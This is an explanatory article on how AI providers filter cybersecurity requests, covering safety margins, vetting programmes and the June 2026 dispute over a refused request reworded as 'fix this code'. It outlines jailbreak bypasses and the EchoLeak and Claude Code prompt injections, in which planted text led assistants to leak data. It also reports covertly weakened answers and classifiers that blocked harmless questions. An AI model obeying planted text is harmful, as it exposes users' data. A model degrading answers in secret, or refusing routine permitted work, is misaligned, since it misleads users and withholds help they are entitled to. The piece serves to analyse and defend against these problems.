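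These classifiers cover only cybersecurity. They don't cover the fraudster who politely asks for a convincing letter, or people who want to cheat at video games or scrape websites. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these activities and doesn't consider others harmful.

### The safety margin and the weaker model

A classifier's verdict on a borderline request is uncertain, so the provider has to choose how much risk to accept. Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has a probability q of being harmful. Let H be the cost of answering a harmful request and L the cost of blocking a harmless one. Weighing the two in the same way as for a model's own refusals, the provider should block the request if:

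q > L / (L + H)

If H is 999 times L, the provider should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. It would then block a request with a 0.5% chance, even though 199 out of 200 such requests are harmless.

Anthropic uses the term *safety margin* for requests that are blocked even though they are probably harmless. The classifier allows only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the extra blocks to frustrate users.

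The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may only get an answer to a request that Anthropic had blocked out of caution. A *universal jailbreak*, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would defeat the margin too. Anthropic reported at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5, but it thinks making any model completely immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

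When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A programmer whose harmless question sets off the classifier gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. This *fallback* lowers L in the formula, which lowers the threshold and makes a wider margin easier to justify.

The fallback model needs safeguards of its own. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, the September update, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A successful attack there is better than one on the stronger model, but it means blocking a request doesn't always end the attack.

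### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
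| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Answered | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

The classifier blocks about 10,100 requests, and only about 1% of them are harmful. In general, if p is the harmful share of requests, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate:

harmful share of blocks = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Raising the catch rate to 100% would block one more harmful request in addition to the 99 already caught, which would barely change the harmful share of blocked requests. Reducing false positives has a much larger effect. About 9% of blocked requests would be harmful at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about half would be at a rate of 0.01%.

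A provider can tolerate blocking mostly honest requests when the only consequence is an answer from a weaker model. But if each block led to a ban, the provider would expel about 100 honest customers for every attacker. Counting blocks per account is of limited help. At a 1% false-positive rate, an honest programmer who sends 500 requests can expect five blocks, and a malware researcher can expect many more. Before closing an account, the provider needs other evidence, such as the shared payment methods that Anthropic used to link distillers' accounts.

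### What the classifiers have achieved

Anthropic's researchers have measured both kinds of error. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. These rules are separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. In its February 2025 announcement of the system, Anthropic reported a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% succeeded against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% against a model with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

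To measure how often the classifiers interfered with ordinary use, the researchers ran them on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's free and paid users. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor system that works in two stages. A *probe*, which uses the numbers the model produces internally and needs little computing power, screens all traffic. It passes suspicious cases to a second, more thorough classifier. The impossibility proofs by Ball and colleagues do not cover such a system.

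The new system ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting on December 1, 2025. For every million requests, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 500 (0.05%). It added 3.5% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

Red-teamers, who test a system by attacking it with permission, found about one serious weakness per 198,000 attempts. None found a universal jailbreak that could get the model to answer all eight of the test's forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

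If the filter in the example refused 0.05% of requests and still caught 99 of the 100 harmful ones, about a fifth of its blocks would be correct. But both papers deal mainly with weapons such as chemical and biological ones, which most people never ask about. Classifying cybersecurity requests is harder because the harmful ones must be picked out from an enormous amount of ordinary programming.

Anthropic estimated at launch that Fable 5's fallback would trigger in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the rate for a system that refuses 0.05% of requests. If each request had a 0.1% chance of triggering the fallback, a session of 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of triggering it.

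Catch rates are less reliable than false-positive rates. A provider can measure false positives on real customers, whose behavior mostly stays the same from month to month. It measures catch rates on attacks that testers already know, but attackers change their methods when one stops working. For example, after the US government temporarily put export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked one reported jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to that technique. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

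### The cost to ordinary users

An average across all users can hide a severe effect on a few topics. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers counted Fable 5's refusals as wrong answers, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. It must have refused more than a third of the questions to lose that many points. Nearly everyone who asks exam questions about chemistry and biology would consider them harmless.

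Even elementary questions could trigger the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The performance loss was smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

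Anthropic later published a cleaner comparison between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, so a difference between their scores should come from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. paddo notes that the lost tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

Such measurements can go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test with harmless exam questions, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. Anthropic has since done so, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a narrower margin that lets through many more harmless biology questions.

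Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In early testing, it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research tasks. Blocked requests about biology now go to Claude Opus 5, while those about cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8.

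Anthropic says the new safeguards are as strong as the old ones. That is plausible, because a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, but the drop in blocks is not evidence for or against the claim. In the example with a million requests, a 60% drop would leave about 4,000 blocks, and that total would be almost the same whether the classifier still caught 99 of the harmful requests or only 80.

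### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic told users when it blocked a cybersecurity or biology request to Fable 5. For requests about developing cutting-edge AI, such as building the systems used to train large models, it instead deliberately weakened the model's answers without telling users. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page *system card*, a document about its abilities and safety, and estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

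Researchers noticed the paragraph within hours of the release on June 9. Goldman (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the restriction would also hold back people who use AI to study diseases.

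Anthropic reversed the decision within two days and apologised. Requests that set off this safeguard would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers who reach the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said it had hidden the safeguard because a visible one takes time to make robust, since people can probe it by trying different wordings and watching which ones it blocks. It said a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives.

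This helps against attackers, but it also harms honest users. Someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or use another tool, while someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it and spend days looking for the fault in their own work. Because users don't know that a safeguard caused the problem, they make few useful complaints, and the provider is less likely to discover that it got a case wrong. Outside testers also can't tell a weak model from a strong one giving weakened answers.

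The safeguard remained contested after Anthropic made it visible. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. In a note added to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited the company for acting quickly but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust. Anthropic had warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, which is a drawback of a safeguard that people can test.

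### Checking the person instead of the request

When two people can send the same words for opposite reasons, a provider can try to find out who they are. Vetting can reduce the share of senders who would misuse an answer. Suppose one in ten people who ask for a working exploit is a criminal, and that an answer brings 1 unit of benefit if it goes to an honest tester and 50 units of harm if it goes to a criminal. Answering a hundred requests from the public would then bring 90 units of benefit and 500 of harm, so the provider should refuse them. If vetting reduces the share of criminals to one in 1,000, answering a hundred requests would bring nearly 100 units of benefit and 5 of expected harm.

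Starting in April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 150 organisations it had selected, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). They received it through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect critical software. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave approved security professionals access to other Claude models with fewer blocks.

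Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version of the program in October with three levels of access, all including Mythos 5.1. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that higher levels have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security checks. Defense Access covers jobs such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and individuals can apply for it. Penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. The third level is Specialized Access.

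OpenAI's programme, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes how individuals must show government identification and pass a "know your customer" check like those banks use. Since September 1, 2026, they have also had to log in with a *hardware-backed passkey*, a credential locked inside a physical device. Members without one have only ordinary access to ChatGPT.

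Approved members can use the models for authorised defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair has fixed a flaw. Some models are available only through the programme. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

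### Who is left out

These programmes suit an established security company better than a person working alone. Companies learn of many flaws through *bug bounties*, in which they pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic puts bug-bounty work in the high-risk category, so a freelancer who needs the model for penetration testing cannot get the necessary access as an individual, and neither can a student who wants to become a penetration tester.

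Providers may also restrict access by location. OpenAI has tightened its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. An honest defender in one of those jurisdictions may need the help as much as anyone. Location and nationality are also hard to check quickly. When the June export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and suspended the model for everyone.

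Members also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters. They must also let Anthropic retain their data, which could be a problem for a consultant who has promised a client confidentiality. Forrester reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, including that of ordinary users.

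Both companies have tried to reach some of the defenders that vetting would miss. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic lets business customers outside its verification programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks fixes. Here Anthropic restricts the task instead of vetting the person, much as a developer might limit what a mail assistant's tools can do.

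### What an identity check cannot prove

An identity check can establish a person's name and employer, but not the reason for a given exploit request. The police sergeant in *Van Buren*, for example, would have passed such a check.

Membership also does not prove that a system's owner has agreed to an attack on it. A penetration tester can have permission to break into one company's network but not another's, and the requests to the model might differ only in an internet address. To verify permission, the provider would have to see the contract and confirm who controls the address.

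A passkey makes it much harder to steal a member's account with a fake login page, but it doesn't prevent a member from lending the account to someone else. Verification reduces the number of malicious users, but neither it nor a passkey can stop prompt injection, which can work through an honest user's account. If an approved researcher's agent reads a web page that contains an attacker's instructions, the resulting requests come from a verified account with fewer blocks than usual.

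OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its vetting checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards. The most dependable benefit of the checks may be deterrence. The distillers' thousands of fraudulent accounts would have been much harder to obtain if each one had required a government document and a physical key. A verified member who misuses a model also leaves a record under their own name.

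### Tighter rules for cryptography

Although the number of blocks has fallen since Fable 5's release, the boundary is becoming stricter in at least one area, cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

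The statement doesn't explain how this will change the rules for particular requests. Fable 5's original rules treated testing web encryption for research as low-risk dual use. Anthropic may now need to distinguish requests to check whether a server uses encryption correctly, which is routine maintenance, from requests to look for faults in the underlying mathematics, which could produce an attack method that no attacker has yet.

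The new safeguards apply to the companies' internal models as well as the ones they sell. Identity checks add little for internal models, because a company already knows who its employees are. The safeguards have to be based on the work itself, but legitimate work can look like an attack. Cryptographers, for example, test whether a cipher is safe by trying to break it.

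## Why did a request to "fix this code" count as a jailbreak?

Programmers fixing a security flaw and attackers exploiting one both have to find it first. In June 2026, this overlap contributed to the US government forcing a widely used model offline. Amazon researchers had found that Claude Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but agreed to fix that code when asked. US officials called this a serious jailbreak. Anthropic called it a narrow one at most, and an outside expert who read the researchers' report said the request did not bypass the safeguards.

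They disagreed partly because "jailbreak" can mean getting past a safeguard, getting help with something illegitimate, or unlocking a dangerous ability. On the published evidence, the new wording did get past a safeguard. But defenders make such requests every day, and weaker models could find the same flaws.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5's safeguards that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

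It is unclear whose idea the test was. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. It also cites a White House official who said the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, about Amazon's findings, and that officials felt they had "proof".

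On Friday, June 12, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to do either, according to Tom's Hardware (*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). But an Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

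That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. When Amodei realised the letter would have this effect, he called Lutnick, who said that was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

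### What the researchers asked for

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

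By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". They turned the output into scripts that test the patches through a manual process with several steps.

Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company had not mentioned this in its first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the technique as finding "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Developers can test a patch by trying the attack to see whether it still works, so the demonstration may have been one of the test scripts Moussouris describes, but neither account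 makes this clear.

*Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a fix can help an attacker because the model has to find the flaw in order to repair it. In the earlier example, a program should reject any input longer than 512 bytes but never checks the length. The repaired version adds that check. Anyone who compares the two versions can see what was missing, and other people may still be running the old one. The attacker would still have to work out how to exploit the flaw.

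### The case for calling it a jailbreak

A safeguard had stopped Fable 5 from reporting security flaws, but rewording the request as "fix this code" got the model to deal with them. The request was a jailbreak if that term covers any prompt that gets past a safeguard, even an ordinary one. Anthropic called the technique a "reported bypass".

Anthropic argued that this part of the safeguard protected little of importance, and described the behaviour as a borderline case within its safety margin. It publicly classifies secure coding as benign, and looking for flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. The researchers therefore first asked for something that Anthropic often blocks out of caution, and then for something it means to allow.

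Anthropic used the word "jailbreak" inconsistently. A spokesperson, discussing a different claim about Fable 5, told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must both bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Amazon's technique would probably fail that test. But in its June 30 account, Anthropic classified all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as "minor" jailbreaks.

Officials were more concerned about the abilities the safeguards were supposed to contain. Sacks described a bypass of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and argued that such a bypass was almost certainly serious. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. By this reasoning, it doesn't matter that a weaker model could find the same flaws, because bypassing its safeguards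 would not release Mythos-level abilities.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks there was no jailbreak, gives the best version of the opposing argument in *The Once and Future Fable 3*. If a bear gets out of its cage and only eats two flowers, the keeper should still worry that it got out. Safety engineers reason this way about near misses. The argument would be strong if the technique had given the researchers free use of Mythos's abilities.

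Officials' accounts differ on how much the technique unlocked. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a larger claim by administration officials that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened Mythos's full hacking abilities. Nothing in Moussouris's description supports the larger claim. The reports do not name the other five companies or describe what they found, and a more serious discovery by one of them would strengthen the government's case.

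*They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials also complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility at launch. It argued that every provider's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that recalling every model with such a weakness would stop all new releases. A rule that tolerates no bypass would be hard for any current model to meet, but that does not settle how serious this bypass was.

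### What the government and Amazon left unsaid

Neither Amazon's report nor the results of the government's own tests are public. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

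When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion is an export-control term for technology reaching people who are not allowed to have it. This explains what kind of harm the department was considering, but not why it thought a request to fix code would cause it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

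Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions". When Fable 5 was about to return, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the guardrails' most important purpose was to keep adversaries from gaining "the ability to do deep vulnerability research". She did not describe her colleagues' technique or call it a jailbreak. Finding known or planted flaws doesn't sound like deep research, so even by Amazon's stated standard it is unclear whether the guardrails had failed in that purpose.

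The government may also have had reasons unrelated to the prompt. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported fears that China could copy the model. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. The more these concerns influenced the order, the less we can infer from it about what officials consider a serious jailbreak.

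### A defensive request

Moussouris argued that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests". Software maintainers need a model that can fix faulty code, explain why each fix matters and write tests for the result. In her view, every capable model has this ability, and removing it would make the model worse at fixing software.

The same three words can come from people with very different aims:

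| Who types "fix this code" | Trying to get past a safeguard? | Legitimate purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer repairing their own program | No | Yes |
| Amazon's researchers testing Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker studying someone else's program | Perhaps | No |

MLCommons' definition of a jailbreak depends on the user's intent, so the researchers' request was a jailbreak but the programmer's identical request is not. A classifier can't distinguish between the users, because all three may send the same code with the same instruction. Open-source code makes this harder, since anyone can download a copy and many people who don't own the project have good reasons to repair it.

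The fact that a request is usually legitimate does not prove that a provider should allow it. Anthropic blocks penetration testing on Fable 5 even though professionals do it every day. Moussouris's stronger argument is that code repair helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders need to repair code all the time, whereas an attacker who learns of a flaw from a patch still has to turn it into an attack.

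Many of her colleagues agreed that the order would hurt defenders. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed it by June 15, including people from Nvidia, Google and Adobe, according to Kahn. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that security teams already used other models for this. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signatories also doubted whether the reported behaviour counted as an offensive capability.

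The letter is good evidence of how much defenders rely on these tools. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read the report. Her own reading of the report is stronger evidence, although Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. Her account of the prompts agrees with the company's, and Mowshowitz wrote in June that he had seen nobody claim she was lying or mistaken.

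### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, at least eight including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. For these flaws, the technique therefore gave an attacker essentially no added capability.

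The comparison does not show whether "fix this code" would have given someone access to Fable 5's rarer abilities on harder code, because even a small model could demonstrate the flaws it covered. Anthropic concluded that the reported technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. That conclusion is reasonable for the examples in the report, but officials were worried about what else the same wording might unlock.

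Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that could settle the matter. Testers would choose real, unpatched programs in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who did not know where the flaws were would then try to exploit the programs using the technique on Fable 5, and others would try with the two weaker models.

If the people using Fable 5 succeeded with 30 programs out of 100 and the others with none, the technique would have unlocked a dangerous capability that the harmless first demonstration didn't reveal. If neither group succeeded, the technique probably gave access only to routine repairs. The testers would have to leave Fable 5's other safeguards running as usual, because a classifier that allowed a simple patch might still block a working exploit.

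None of the parties has publicly reported such a comparison. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, and these may have addressed the question. Outsiders don't have the results, so they can judge the examples Anthropic and Moussouris described but not anything else officials may have seen.

### The new classifier

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to negotiate. A US official told Axios that the company at first wanted to prove it had already fixed the problem. According to the official, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, said the company's changes weren't good enough. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since officials might have thought the safeguards were strong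 and still wanted them to block one more technique.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," he wrote, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Users got Fable 5 back on July 1.

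It came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The high block rate counts against the first part, at least for that technique. The second part held up better. Debugging is "literally 'fix this code,'" as Mowshowitz observed in *Fable 6*, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sent them to Opus 4.8.

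In July, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She also feared that other US companies would adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid export controls of their own. Meanwhile, US export controls don't stop attackers from using foreign models or models with downloadable weights.

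Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocked, so it is hard to estimate how much it hinders defenders. The effect may be small for flaws like those in Amazon's report, because Opus 4.8 could find them too. For the same reason, sending an attacker to Opus 4.8 does little to keep those flaws hidden. The block makes a real difference only when a flaw is too hard for the weaker model. It may then stop an attacker from finding a way in, or leave a defender's software unrepaired.

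Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often each happens and how soon attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. In June, Moussouris expected many foreign and openly available models to match Fable and Mythos within months. Meanwhile, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks to help companies and governments decide which ones need urgent action.

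## When does an undesired output count as a security vulnerability?

The companies took the idea for their scale from software security, where each known flaw has an identifying number and a severity score. That system works well when a stranger's input exposes somebody else's data, but poorly when a chatbot gives a harmful answer to the person who asked for it. Most providers still keep such answers out of their ordinary security programmes.

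### How engineers number and score ordinary flaws

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone on the internet can read the private files on a certain make of web server. She reports this privately to the maker, who reproduces the problem, finds the faulty code and writes a patch. Under *coordinated disclosure*, she waits an agreed period, often a few months, before publishing her findings, so that customers can install the patch before attackers learn of the flaw.

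The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The US non-profit MITRE has run the CVE list since 1999, and most large software makers can assign numbers to flaws in their own products. The list's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading, altering or blocking something they shouldn't. Two flaws generally get separate numbers if the maker could fix one without fixing the other.

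The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, owns it, and the latest version is 4.0, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. The previous version, 3.1, has a simpler formula. For a flaw whose effects stay within the faulty component, it adds two parts and rounds up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

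exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

AV describes how the attacker reaches the flaw, AC describes how complicated the attack is, PR describes what privileges it needs, and UI describes whether someone else has to act, for example by clicking a link. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The web server flaw is as easy to exploit as possible, so the first four values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and exploitability is 3.89. The attacker can read everything but change nothing, so C is 0.56, I and A are zero, and impact is 3.60. The total of 7.48 rounds up to 7.5. If the attacker needed an ordinary login, PR would fall to 0.62 and the score to 6.5.

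### Why a bad answer fits poorly

Whoever receives a report has to reproduce the problem, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works once in 20 attempts, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

An engineer can't trace a bad answer to a faulty line of code, because the answer comes from all of the model's weights together. This makes flaws hard to count, since ten prompts that elicit instructions for making the same poison could count as ten flaws or one.

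A provider usually can't fix one bad answer without affecting others. Further refusal training changes how the model handles similar requests, and the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June also blocked routine debugging more often. A narrow fix may block the reported wording while dozens of similar ones still work.

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account may not have read, altered or blocked access to anything that belongs to someone else. They have broken the provider's content rules, which differ between companies.

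### A prompt injection with a CVE number

Prompt injection fits the traditional system better because the victim is someone other than the attacker. In 2025, Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents.

The attack started with an email that got past Microsoft's filter for injected commands because its instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. When an employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with other documents and followed its instructions. It put private information into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent that information out when it tried to load the image. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

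Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711, gave it a severity score of 9.3 and fixed it on its own servers. It said no customers had been affected. Parts of the attack relied on ordinary software faults. For example, Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. Engineers could fix such a fault and test the repair with the same email, without needing a model that always distinguishes the user's instructions from those in an email.

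Anthropic assigned a CVE number, CVE-2025-55284, to a similar flaw in its coding agent, Claude Code. The list of commands the agent could run without asking the user was too broad, so planted text could lead it to read a file and send the contents elsewhere. The CVE entry attributes the flaw to the list, and Anthropic fixed it by changing the software.

### What the bug bounties accept

The four largest providers all pay or thank outsiders who report conventional flaws, such as a faulty login. They differ more in how they treat reports about a model's output.

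| Provider | Jailbreaks | Text planted by a third party | Harmful or false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Excluded | Accepted if it causes harm such as data theft or an unauthorised action | Excluded; users can report them inside the product |
| Microsoft | Excluded if they affect only the person prompting | Accepted if it affects another user's data or account | Excluded from security bounties |
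| OpenAI | Mostly excluded, with special programmes for biological risks | Accepted if it reliably hijacks someone's agent | Excluded from the general bounty |
| Anthropic | Accepted for hacking with Fable 5 and, from approved researchers, for weapons | Has issued a CVE number for a flaw in Claude Code | No general bounty |

Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It covers planted text that makes an assistant unlock somebody's front door, but not a user who persuades a chatbot to write something offensive. Google excludes content problems because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's success against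 the "fix this code" technique supports them, though the extra false alarms that came with it also support Google's view that a good repair takes more than one quick change.

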